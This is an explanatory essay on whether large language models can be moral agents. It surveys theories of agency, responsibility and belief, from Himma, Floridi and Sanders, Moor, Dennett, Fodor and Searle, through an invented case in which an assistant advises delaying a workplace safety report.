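# Whether large language models can be moral agents, and how they shape human decisions either way

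## The question and the terms it needs

A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly, and others can hold it accountable for what it does. Adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers have long argued over what else might qualify, including animals, companies and machines. Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that predict and produce text. They have become a new subject of this argument because they can discuss moral problems fluently and people act on their output.

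An invented case shows what is in dispute. Ruth, a technician at an ammonia-cooled cold-storage warehouse, finds that her colleague Martin has signed the record for a safety-valve test he never did. She starts a message to the safety office but hesitates, because Martin is a friend and is having a hard year. She asks an assistant (a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude) whether to report him. The assistant recommends talking to Martin privately and giving him a week to do the test before taking the matter further. Ruth follows the advice. On the fourth day the pressure rises, the valve sticks, and leaking ammonia damages a cleaner's lungs.

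A kind friend might have given the same advice. The assistant probably helped cause the injury, since Ruth would otherwise have sent her message, but Martin's forgery and Ruth's own delay were also causes. Did the assistant act, or did something merely happen in a data centre? If it acted, did it act wrongly, given that it had only Ruth's description? If it acted wrongly, can anyone fairly blame it? Could anyone wrong the assistant, for example by lying to it or deleting it?

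Answering yes to one of these questions often leaves the next one open. Something can cause harm without acting, and a person can do harm but have a good excuse. Only the last question concerns what people may do to the assistant.

Ordinary English blurs these distinctions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that in the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" the verb presents the program as a speaker. "Advised" does the same in Ruth's case. Using such verbs is harmless as long as nobody treats them as evidence that the program really speaks or advises.

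### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry begins with a very broad sense of the word, in which anything that brings about a change in something else is an agent. A storm that tears off a roof is an agent in that sense. Philosophers usually mean something narrower, a being with the capacity to act. On the standard conception, which Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson established, acting depends on intention, so a storm does not qualify. On one version of that conception, an event is someone's action if it is intentional under at least one description. In the entry's example, a person turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something she did, because she turned on the light intentionally. In the same way, Ruth left a cleaner working near a faulty valve when she delayed, though she intended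 only to give Martin a week.

Some definitions of agency require less. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, discusses one by Christian List and Philip Pettit, in which an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how it requires things to be, and the capacity to intervene when the two don't match. A simple robot meets this definition. Dai allows that an LLM may too, since its internal numbers represent things, its instructions and training supply the goal, and it intervenes by producing text. But the definition is easy to meet, and Dai denies that meeting it makes a system a moral agent.

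Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, makes the same distinction with everyday examples. People and dogs both act, but a tree growing leaves does not. Only an agent can be a moral agent, but a dog is an agent without being a moral agent, because moral agency involves being accountable under moral standards. An owner may scold or muzzle a dog that bites a visitor without thinking the dog broke a promise or neglected a duty. Brey (2014) finds three features that recur in definitions of a moral agent: it can reason, judge and act on the basis of right and wrong; others expect it to follow moral standards; and it is responsible for its actions and accountable for their consequences. There is long-standing disagreement about which capacities these features require, including whether consciousness is one of them.

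A moral patient is something that others can wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* entry describes this as mattering morally for one's own sake. Kant held that people should not be cruel to animals because cruelty might make them crueller to one another, a reason that protects animals for the sake of human beings rather than their own. The argument that users should not insult an assistant because rudeness is a bad habit is of the same kind. It may give users a good reason to be polite, but it does not make the assistant a moral patient.

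An infant shows that a being can be wronged without being able to do wrong. If a baby pulls a tablecloth and brings down a kettle that scalds someone, nobody thinks the baby did wrong. But almost everybody thinks that someone who scalded the baby on purpose would have wronged it.

| | Can cause harm | Acts | Is a moral agent | Is a moral patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Yes | No | No | No |
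| Infant | Yes | In a limited way | No | Yes |
| Dog | Yes | Yes | No, on the usual view | Yes, on most views |
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The table has no column for giving good moral advice, which Freire and colleagues treat as part of a separate matter, moral competence. Moral competence means picking out the morally relevant considerations and producing judgments that suit the situation. A reader could grade the reply to Ruth for moral competence, noting that it gave due weight to friendship and too little to the people working near the valve, without learning whether the assistant had done anything it should be held responsible for.

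### Three senses of responsibility

The senses of "responsible" that matter here concern something that has already happened. The word sometimes means "having a duty" instead, as in "the warehouse is responsible for testing its valves".

Causal responsibility is the least demanding of them. A valve is causally responsible for a leak if it helped cause the leak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry warns against inferring anything moral from this. A young child can cause an outcome without meeting the general conditions for moral responsibility. If a competent adult flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect, she clearly helped cause it, but it is doubtful whether she is to blame.

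Answerability is openness to a demand for reasons. According to Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a person is morally responsible for a thing if it makes sense, in principle, to ask her to justify it, and that makes sense when the thing reflects her own judgments about what counts in favour of what. "Why are you so short?" could at most be a request for an explanation, since a person's height doesn't express a judgment. Ruth is answerable for waiting. If she asks the assistant "Why did you tell me to wait?", it will produce several good paragraphs of reasons, but on Smith's account these don't settle whether it is answerable for its advice. Smith says that a person need not remember her reasons, or ever have consciously thought about them, so long as she had them and one can reasonably expect her to defend them. The test therefore concerns what lay behind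 the original advice, and the assistant could defend that advice fluently afterwards even if no such reasons lay behind it.

Holding people accountable means demanding certain conduct of them and blaming them, through resentment, reproach or punishment, when they fall short. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the philosopher Gary Watson thought this raises questions of fairness that do not arise when we only trace an action to someone's values. For example, it might be unfair to punish a man for cruelty if his upbringing made it overwhelmingly difficult for him to learn respect for others, even though the cruelty reflects his own values.

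Philosophers disagree about whether answerability and accountability are distinct. Shoemaker (2011), in an article also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, holds that they are, and adds attributability, which concerns whether something reflects on a person's character. One of his examples is a mother who still cares for her son, a serial killer, though she judges him worthless. He thinks that her care shows something about who she is, but that asking her to justify it would be pointless. Smith doubts the example because a mother who had given the boy up at birth would presumably not feel this way, which suggests that the care is based on reasons, namely their years together. Smith holds that accountability is simply answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to another person.

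The dispute bears on Ruth's assistant. Shoemaker later used his three kinds of responsibility to deal with people at the margins of responsibility. According to *Responsibility from the Margins* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this means someone may be responsible in one sense and not in another. If he is right, a machine might conceivably be answerable for its judgments without being a fit target for resentment. Smith's view leaves much less room for this. She adds that answerability alone never shows that a person deserves criticism, because the conduct must also have violated some moral norm.

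### How a language model becomes an assistant and an AI agent

Much of the argument turns on what kind of thing produced the reply, so the mechanism needs a plain description.

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given a stretch of text, it estimates how likely each token on the list is to come next, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model passages from an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to give that token a higher probability. After enough repetitions, the weights hold a good deal of information about grammar, the world and how people argue, because all of it helps with prediction.

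At this stage the network only continues text. Given Ruth's question, it might produce three more questions, like those on an advice forum page. So its developers train it further on examples of good replies. They also have people compare alternative replies, or have another model compare them using written principles, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more probable. The company that runs the service usually adds standing instructions that the user never sees. The result is the assistant, a conversational character with a fairly steady manner. Some of the tact in the reply to Ruth may well have come from raters who preferred gentle answers during this further training.

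The network still yields only probabilities, and something has to turn them into words. A sampling step picks one token, usually with an element of chance, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If $c$ is the conversation so far and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens of the reply, then the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities from which the sampling step picks:

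$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid c, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Suppose, with made-up figures, that the model had a 60% chance of advising Ruth to talk to Martin first and a 40% chance of advising her to go to the safety office. Ruth could then have asked again and received the opposite advice. If a thousand employees asked the same question, the model would advise about 600 of them to talk to Martin first.

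Recent systems also produce intermediate text before the final answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant gains in capability to this technique. Dai notes that running a model does not update its weights, so Ruth's conversation leaves them unchanged. If she comes back after the accident, the earlier exchange can affect the new reply only if some software has stored it and puts it back into the model's input.

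Storage of that kind and tools are the two additions that turn an LLM into what the industry calls an AI agent. To give the model tools, a surrounding program reads its output, and when the output has the form of a command (search this database, send this email), the program carries out the command and pastes the result into the text. The model then continues from there, and the loop repeats until the task is finished. In a second version of the case, the warehouse has connected such a system to its maintenance records, and the system finds the forged entry itself and either files a report or files nothing. Dai observes that a model doesn't do action A just by outputting the sentence "action A is better than action B." In the first version Ruth was the one who waited, whereas in the second, what happens next follows from the output without a human decision in between.

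Calling a system an "AI agent" does not settle whether it is a moral agent. Dai says machine-learning researchers use "agent" as shorthand for certain functions of a program. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about philosophy and AI, notes how common the label has become in terms such as "autonomous agents" and "conversational agents". Freire and colleagues prefer "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits.

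By late 2026, people rely on such systems for many kinds of work. Assistants draft letters, explain contracts and medical results, and answer questions like Ruth's. AI agents write and run software, search records and carry out multi-step office tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes AI agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. It found that they were increasingly capable and reliable, but still made basic errors that limited their usefulness in many settings. It also found that general-purpose AI was spreading rapidly in some places and unevenly across countries.

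### Two separate questions

Ruth's case raises two questions. The first is whether an LLM, or an assistant or AI agent built from it, is a moral agent. That depends on what moral agency requires and on what goes on inside these systems. The second is how, and how much, a system involved in many decisions changes what people decide and do. That depends on who consults it, what it tends to output and how far they follow it. Both questions bear on who is to blame. If the assistant is a moral agent, it may share the blame. Otherwise, the blame falls on people and organisations, or on nobody.

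Knowing whether assistants are moral agents wouldn't tell us how they affect people's decisions. If philosophers proved that they are, we still wouldn't know how many employees had put off a report after reading a reply like Ruth's, since a moral agent can give advice without changing anyone's mind. If philosophers proved that they aren't, the employees would still have put off their reports, and the cleaner would still have damaged lungs. Knowing how many decisions assistants had swayed wouldn't tell us whether they are moral agents either. A moral agent could sway a hundred thousand decisions, but so could a machine that printed the same words from a stored list. If assistants had swayed almost none, that would show only that few people had listened.

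## What philosophers have required of a moral agent

Ruth's assistant did wrong only if it is the kind of thing that can do wrong, and philosophers have set very different conditions for that. Some require the candidate to have a certain kind of mind, while others consider only its behaviour. An assistant could therefore meet one set of conditions and fail another, even if everyone agreed on how it works.

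### The standard view

In Himma's account of the standard view, a moral agent must first be an agent, which for him means an intentional being that performs acts. It must also be able to choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. He reports that philosophers generally consider these two capacities necessary and, together, sufficient for moral agency.

Free choice requires at least that a being directly causes its own behaviour. Himma imagines someone who injects another person with a drug that makes the victim helplessly angry. The victim does not freely choose what he does in that rage. The condition is harder to apply to a machine. The network's computation produced the advice to Ruth, but its developers had set the weights, and either the computation or the developers could arguably be called the direct cause.

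Himma breaks knowledge of right and wrong down into four abilities. First, a moral agent has to understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible". Second, it has to grasp basic principles, such as that one must not intentionally harm people who have done nothing to warrant it. Third, it has to pick out the facts that make a principle relevant. Fourth, it has to apply the principle correctly to clear cases, for example by seeing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person. At the warehouse, the relevant fact was that people worked near an untested valve. Someone who could recite every moral rule but could never see why that fact mattered would lack the third ability.

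Judged by its text, an assistant seems to meet this condition, because it uses moral vocabulary correctly and readily condemns acts such as setting fire to people. But "understand" and "grasp" refer to states of mind, so a sceptic can accept that the assistant writes such text and still deny that it meets the condition. Himma also thinks that each of his conditions presupposes consciousness.

Other versions of the standard view have stronger or weaker requirements. Coeckelbergh (2009) describes one in which an action results from a mental state, such as a desire or an intention, but the agent need not be free or rational. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a disagreement about which motives a moral agent must be capable of. On the weakest view, it need only be able to obey rules such as the one against stealing, even if only from fear of punishment. An intermediate view accepts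 altruistic impulses as motives. On Kant's view, a moral agent must be able to rise above its feelings and act for the sake of the moral law. A cashier who was capable of honesty only when being filmed would be a moral agent on the weakest view but not on Kant's.

### Moral agency without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue for a concept of moral agent that does not require free will, mental states or responsibility. They call their subject "mind-less morality".

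In their view, whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which somebody describes it, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to record. A car's owner may record where it is parked and whether the alarm is on, while a mechanic records the condition of the engine and an insurer records the market value. All three descriptions are accurate, but only the mechanic's helps answer a question about the engine.

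At a given level, a system is always in some state, and a rule takes it from that state to the next. In simplified notation, with $s_t$ for the state at time $t$, $x_t$ for whatever input arrives (possibly none) and $\delta$ for the rule:

$$s_{t+1} = \delta(s_t, x_t)$$

Floridi and Sanders call a system an agent if it has three properties at the chosen level. Interactivity means the system and its surroundings act on each other. Autonomy means the system can change its state without responding directly to an interaction. Adaptability means its interactions can change the rule $\delta$ itself. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), a system with all three can learn its own way of operating from experience.

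They illustrate how much the level matters with Menace, a device that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. Menace has a matchbox for each of about 300 positions, and the beads in each box stand for the available moves. To make a move, an operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move Menace made, and after a draw or a win, adds beads for those moves. After enough games, Menace never loses.

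Someone who watches Menace play a single game sees it respond to its opponent and move unpredictably, but can't see it learn. Over a long series of games, an observer can also see it learn, so at that level Menace has all three properties and is an agent. Someone who looks inside the boxes sees that the operator always follows the same rule, drawing at random from the beads in a box, and that only the number of beads changes. At that level Menace isn't adaptive, so it isn't an agent.

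Much the same is true of an assistant. When a user tells it to stop apologising and it stops, the user sees a system that has learned from experience, while an engineer sees fixed weights and a longer input. An assistant does nothing until somebody writes to it, but this need not rule out autonomy, since Floridi and Sanders count Menace as autonomous even though it waits for its opponent. An AI agent that works for an hour without further instructions meets the autonomy condition more clearly.

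To get from agents to moral agents, Floridi and Sanders add only one condition. A moral agent is an agent capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. Whether it is a good or a bad one depends on a threshold. Suppose that $o_1, \dots, o_n$ are the recorded features, that $f$ combines them into one number, and that $\tau$ is the highest value people will tolerate. The agent is good if, at all times,

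$$f(o_1, \dots, o_n) \le \tau$$

and it is bad if the number ever exceeds $\tau$. For a spam filter, $f$ could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For an assistant, it could be the percentage of replies about safety hazards that recommend delay. With a tolerance of 5%, a model that recommended delay in 60% of its replies to people like Ruth would be a bad agent. People decide what to record and how much to tolerate, however, so the ethical judgment in this calculation is entirely theirs.

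Floridi and Sanders also distinguish accountability from responsibility, and they require less for accountability than the word usually implies. An agent is morally accountable for an outcome if it is the source of the outcome and the outcome is morally good or evil. To be morally responsible, and so open to praise and blame, the agent also needs the right intentional states. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid both, so he was accountable without being responsible. The same is true of a search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried climber, because the dog is the source of something good but treats the search as a game.

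Floridi and Sanders use "accountability" in a much weaker sense than usual. Their notion is closer to causal responsibility, but it applies only to agents. If a machine is accountable for harm, they think people may modify, disconnect or delete it, but they concede that blaming it would be ridiculous.

### Moor's four grades

James Moor avoided a single cut-off. Moor (2009), in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, grades machines, including software, by how ethics enters into what they do:

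- An ethical impact agent has ethical consequences, whether anyone intended them or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine has to pay out the right amount.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about varied situations and work out what should be done, even when principles conflict.
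- A full ethical agent makes ethical judgments and also has features such as consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's example is a normal adult human.

Moor recommended that researchers aim for explicit ethical agents, which he then regarded as futuristic. He saw no need to wait for consciousness or free will, since a chess program plays well without either. He wasn't much worried about blame, because if a machine below the top grade malfunctioned, people could hold it causally responsible and repair it. This is close to what Floridi and Sanders propose.

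Moor's test for competence was to ask the machine to justify its decisions. Justifications at least as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers would be evidence of competence in that area. Today's assistants arguably pass. The one that advised Ruth weighed friendship against safety, however badly, and could argue for its answer at length. But Moor also says that an explicit ethical agent acts *from* ethics and not merely in accordance with it. A persuasive justification doesn't establish that, or answerability on Smith's account.

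### Asking about practices instead

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) argue that the debate over what makes something a moral agent is stuck between standard conceptions, like Himma's, and functionalist ones, like Floridi and Sanders's. They call the debate "conceptually confused and practically inert". They propose that philosophers stop asking which conditions a moral agent must meet and ask instead how far people ought to include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible.

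In the warehouse case, this would split one question into several. Should the accident inquiry ask the assistant for its reasons? Should the report name it as a source of the harm, or only the company that runs it? Does it make sense for Ruth to resent it? Answering yes to one does not commit anyone to answering yes to the others, and the inquiry could settle some of them without a theory of mind. For example, it could reasonably name the assistant as a source of the harm simply because Ruth followed its advice.

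The proposal works less well for resentment. Whether it makes sense to resent the assistant seems to depend on whether it could have understood what it was doing, or could care about being reproached, which are the sort of conditions Behdadi and Munthe wanted to avoid. Asking about practices shows where these conditions matter, but we still need them. In a later thesis, *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, Behdadi keeps the notion of moral agency but treats it as the competence to take part in practices of holding responsible. Behdadi argues that moral agency in animals and AI systems is more plausible than people commonly assume when we look at the social setting rather than at features inside the individual.

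### Where the lists disagree

Floridi and Sanders's approach explicitly covers children, dogs and thermostats. Moor does not grade children or dogs, so those entries follow from his definitions. Behdadi and Munthe pose a question without giving a verdict, so the last column lists practices that people might consider.

| | Himma | Floridi and Sanders | Moor | Behdadi and Munthe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
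| Adult | Moral agent | Moral agent, accountable and usually responsible | Full | Blame, punishment, promises |
| Young child | Agent, not yet a moral agent | Moral agent, accountable only | At least ethical impact | Scolding and teaching, not criminal trial |
| Dog | Agent, not a moral agent | Moral agent, accountable only | Ethical impact | Training and praise |
| Thermostat | Not an agent | Not an agent, unless it can revise its own settings | Ethical impact, or implicit with a safety cut-off | None beyond repair |
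| Assistant | Disputed, because its mental states are | Moral agent as users see it, accountable only; not as engineers see it | Implicit, arguably explicit | Open, practice by practice |

Himma disagrees with Floridi and Sanders about whether the dog is a moral agent because they use the term differently. Himma uses it for a bearer of blame, while Floridi and Sanders use it for a source of good and evil. Both sides could agree that a dog can save a life or bite a visitor, and that nobody should put it on trial. The child is a similar case. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) points to the same difference, noting that Himma tries to give a general definition of moral agency, whereas Floridi and Sanders propose to change the existing description.

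For the same reason, much of the dispute about machines is over what "moral agent" means. "The assistant is a moral agent" may mean only that it is an adaptive system whose output can do harm, which hardly anyone would deny at the user's level of description. It may also mean that the assistant can deserve blame. Floridi and Sanders did not intend their three criteria to show that, and they too require intentional states for responsibility. So on either account, deciding whether the assistant is to blame for the cleaner's injury requires asking about its mental states.

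### Does the undemanding view count too much?

The main objection to Floridi and Sanders is that their class of moral agents is far too large, since it can include spam filters and companies. Their own examples of agents include a paint whose electrical properties change when the structure beneath it vibrates dangerously. Brey objects that calling artefacts moral agents hides important differences between them and people.

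Floridi and Sanders reply that the class of agents is smaller than it looks. An ordinary thermostat reacts to the temperature but doesn't change unprompted or learn, and most objects are not agents at any level of abstraction. They concede that their view still enlarges the class, and they accept this as its main drawback because of what the view makes possible. Teams write software, managers change it, and programmers assemble it partly from components of uncertain origin, so it may be impossible to trace a harm to any individual. If the software itself can count as the source of the harm, people can censure and correct it without first finding a person to blame. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), one contributor defends an even broader technical definition of "agent", one that covers both thermostats and humans, because it suits the purposes of people who build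 artificial agents.

These replies show that a word for such sources of harm would be useful, but not that the word should be "moral agent". The warehouse can withdraw an assistant that gives dangerous advice without calling it an agent, just as it can scrap a valve that sticks.

The choice of level is a more serious problem. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* contrasts the user's view of an artificial agent with the designer's. It argues that if the agent follows a table of instructions it cannot modify, the designer's view reveals a difference between the agent and a human being, the agent is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. An LLM whose weights stay fixed during use is in much the same position.

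Floridi and Sanders would answer that some levels of abstraction serve a given purpose better than others. They think a level that leaves out the code is appropriate for software whose users cannot read it. But then a company could make its product a moral agent by keeping the code secret, and could reverse this by publishing it. The designer's level looks like the better choice for deciding who should answer for the advice to Ruth, because it draws attention to the people who could have built the system differently.

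### Why the demanding lists begin with beliefs and desires

Floridi and Sanders's list is unusual in leaving out mental states. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes the dominant view as tying agency to internal states such as beliefs and desires. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) likewise reports that in standard theory, desires, beliefs or emotions drive actions and reasons guide them.

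One reason for this is the link between acting and intending. Ruth waited because she wanted to spare Martin and believed that a week's delay was safe. Her desire gave her a goal, and her belief connected waiting with that goal. If she had lacked either, her failure to send the message would have been something that happened to her, as it would have been if she had fainted at her desk. Since only an agent can be a moral agent, a theory that explains action by beliefs and desires will make them its first requirements for moral agency.

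Judgments of right and wrong also depend on beliefs and intentions. Two nurses might each give a patient a fatal injection, one believing that the syringe holds the prescribed medicine and the other knowing that it holds poison and wanting the patient dead. Their movements are the same, but only the second nurse is a murderer. The excuses "I didn't know" and "I didn't mean to" are about beliefs and intentions, so they make no sense for something that has neither.

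The other conditions on the demanding lists depend on these states. Himma's second capacity, knowledge of right and wrong, is hard to make sense of in something without beliefs. Free choice involves doing one thing rather than another based on what one wants. Even the weakest motive the Routledge entry allows, fear of punishment, combines a belief about what will happen with a wish to avoid it.

Moral agency requires more than beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett calls anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict by attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to it an intentional system. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that he holds every moral agent must be an intentional system, but that many intentional systems, including infants and complex animals, are not moral agents. A dog that scratches at a cupboard because it wants a biscuit and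 believes there is one inside is an intentional system, but it is not morally to blame for the scratches.

*A Criminology of Machines* takes the dominant view to imply that AI agents have no agency at all. That follows only if AI agents lack beliefs and desires, which the view itself does not establish. If LLMs do lack them, they fail the demanding lists of requirements however well they discuss morality, though they could still be moral agents in Floridi and Sanders's sense. Even if LLMs have beliefs and desires, it is still unclear whether they are free and know right from wrong.

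## What it takes to have beliefs and desires

Whether an LLM has beliefs and desires depends partly on what beliefs and desires are. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), observe that nearly every theory explains them by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. Which of the two a theory puts first rarely matters for people, who have both, but it matters a great deal for a machine, which might behave just as a believer would while working quite differently inside.

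### One chess program, three predictions

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. He distinguishes three strategies, or stances, the player could use.

She could take the physical stance and predict the machine's move from the state of its parts and the laws of nature, following the electrical signals through every circuit. In principle this would give the right answer, but nobody could keep track of so many parts. People mostly use the physical stance when something breaks, for example to predict that a computer standing in flood water won't respond.

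She could instead take the design stance, ignoring the circuits and following the program's instructions. If the instructions are to score every position the machine could reach in three moves and head for the best one, she can do the same calculations and get the same result, as long as nothing malfunctions. Dennett thought the best programs of his day were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

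The player can still take the intentional stance. She assumes that the computer has information about where the pieces are and has the goal of winning, then works out the most rational move for it to make. If she leaves her queen where a bishop can safely take it, she can expect the computer to take it, without knowing anything about the code. This strategy fails when a design flaw makes the program miss the best move.

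The computer is an intentional system because taking the intentional stance lets us predict its behavior. It doesn't matter what the computer is made of or whether it is conscious. A mouse is an intentional system too, since anyone who sees it between a cat and a piece of cheese can predict which way it will run. Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), even includes a potted ivy that grows round a corner as if it wanted light and expected to find some there, though he admits it is a very low-grade intentional system.

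### Whether the patterns are real

In 1971 Dennett dismissed doubts about whether a chess-playing computer really has beliefs, because a player would predict the same moves whether he called its states beliefs or "information complexes". Dennett later argued that belief is more than the useful fiction this suggests. He imagined Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker phoning in an order for shares. The broker could have used other words or another telephone with the same effect on the market. Martians who had only the physical stance would miss what these different sequences of movements have in common, which is that the broker wants the shares and believes this is a way to get them.

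In a 1991 paper called "Real Patterns", Dennett connected the reality of a pattern with compression. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, even when the description has to include exceptions. A rough calculation with invented figures shows how this applies to chess. Suppose a program makes 1,000 moves and has 30 legal moves to choose from each time. Recording one choice among 30 takes about 4.9 binary digits (bits), so the complete list takes about 4,900. Now suppose the program makes the best move 80% of the time. Someone who can work out the best moves for herself needs to know only when the program departed from them and what it played instead:

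$$1000 \times H(0.2) + 200 \times \log_2 29 \approx 722 + 972 \approx 1{,}700 \text{ bits}$$

Here $H(0.2)$, about 0.72, is the average number of bits per move needed to mark the exceptions. Treating the program as trying to win shortens the record by almost two-thirds, and this would be true even if nobody had noticed it.

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) illustrates what "well enough" might mean. Saying that an apple falls because it desires to reach the ground is no simpler than explaining the fall by gravity, and is probably less accurate at predicting what the apple would do in other circumstances, so the apple does not count as having that desire. A person who buys a cup of coffee does count as desiring it, because an explanation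 in terms of her cells would be far more complicated, without enough extra accuracy to make up for it.

### Belief and desire as a pair

Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire more exactly, treating them together as dispositions to act. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Ruth's desire to spare Martin disposes her to do whatever would spare him if her beliefs are true. Her belief that a week's delay is safe disposes her to act in ways that would get her what she wants if the delay is safe.

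In simplified form, let $B$ be the set of ways the world could be that fit everything an agent believes, and let $D$ be the set of outcomes that she wants. If $o(a, w)$ is the outcome of doing $a$ when the world is $w$, she is disposed to choose an action $a$ such that

$$o(a, w) \in D \quad \text{for every } w \in B$$

A single action fits many pairs of $B$ and $D$. Ruth's delay would also fit a desire to injure the cleaner together with a belief that the valve would stick. What she would do in other situations can rule this pair out. For example, she would have warned the cleaner if she had seen the pressure rising. But some strange pairs may fit everything she would ever do. Stalnaker therefore adds that beliefs must depend on the facts in the right way. A state of Ruth's counts as the belief that the valve is untested partly because, in normal conditions, she would be in that state only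 if the valve was untested.

### Representations inside the system

Jerry Fodor thought that behaviour is only evidence of belief. On his version of representationalism, believing that Martin will keep his job means having an internal structure that means "Martin will keep his job" and functions as a belief in one's thinking. In someone else, a structure with the same meaning could function as a desire. Fodor held that these structures have parts, as sentences do, which would explain why anyone who can think that Ruth pities Martin can also think that Martin pities Ruth.

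Goldstein and Levinstein draw two conditions from Fodor's work. The representations must help cause the system's behaviour, and reasoning with them must follow patterns that people recognise from everyday psychology. If Ruth represents the valve as untested and untested valves as dangerous, these two states should tend to produce a third that represents the valve as dangerous.

Dennett heard a chess programmer complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Knowing this could help an opponent, but no instruction in the program mentioned bringing the queen out early. The habit resulted from many other instructions working together. Dennett concluded that a system can have a belief without storing it anywhere. Fodor disagreed, arguing that a system must represent the thoughts it works through, though not the rules it follows in doing so.

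Dennett thought that a system's inner workings mattered. *Intentional Systems* compares explaining behaviour by beliefs to taking out a loan. The explanation assumes that the system is rational, and scientists repay the loan by finding mechanisms that produce the behaviour without understanding anything themselves. He also conceded that a successful prediction from the intentional stance doesn't confirm any particular account of how a system works. So even if people could predict an assistant perfectly by attributing beliefs to it, a representationalist would still want to examine its inner workings.

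### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's objection applies to Fodor as well as to Dennett. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way, so its intentionality (its being about something) is derived. Likewise, the forged entry in the warehouse's records represents a safety test only to people who can read it. A thought about milk seems different, because it is about milk even if nobody interprets it. Searle called this intrinsic intentionality and argued that running a program is never enough to produce it.

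In an argument published in 1980, Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters to those in the rulebook, copies out the characters it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker is answering. But the man understands none of the questions, even though he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough to make a computer understand Chinese either.

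Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Other critics propose putting the program in a robot with cameras, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Searle says the cameras would only give the man more symbols.

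Neither answer is decisive. A man who had memorised such an enormous set of rules might contain understanding that he could not report, much as people do a lot of mental processing without being aware of it. Searle's argument makes it hard to assume that the right program guarantees understanding. But it doesn't show that no machine can understand, and Searle didn't claim that it did, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine.

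Dennett rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality. In one of his examples, a drinks machine built for American quarters enters a certain state when someone inserts one. Its owner then moves it to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. The state that used to indicate a quarter now indicates the Panamanian coin, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought that human mental states also get their meaning from their function, which natural selection gave them. If he is right, all intentionality is derived, and being designed by people doesn't by itself prevent an assistant from having beliefs.

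### A thermostat, a chess program and a stored table

Simple machines show how far these theories differ. A thermostat has one state that varies with the temperature and one way of affecting it. The chess program has detailed information about the board and can choose among many moves. The hardest case is an imaginary machine that Ned Block described in 1981.

Block's machine can hold a sensible conversation for an hour because its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. It never works anything out, so Block thought it was about as intelligent as a toaster, however intelligent its programmers had been.

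| | Dennett | Fodor | Searle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | An intentional system at most marginally | No beliefs, because it has nothing to reason with | Derived intentionality only |
| Chess program | An intentional system within chess | Possibly has beliefs, if its representations play the right parts | Derived intentionality only |
| Block's machine | An intentional system, if it could exist | No beliefs, because it only looks up replies | Derived intentionality only |

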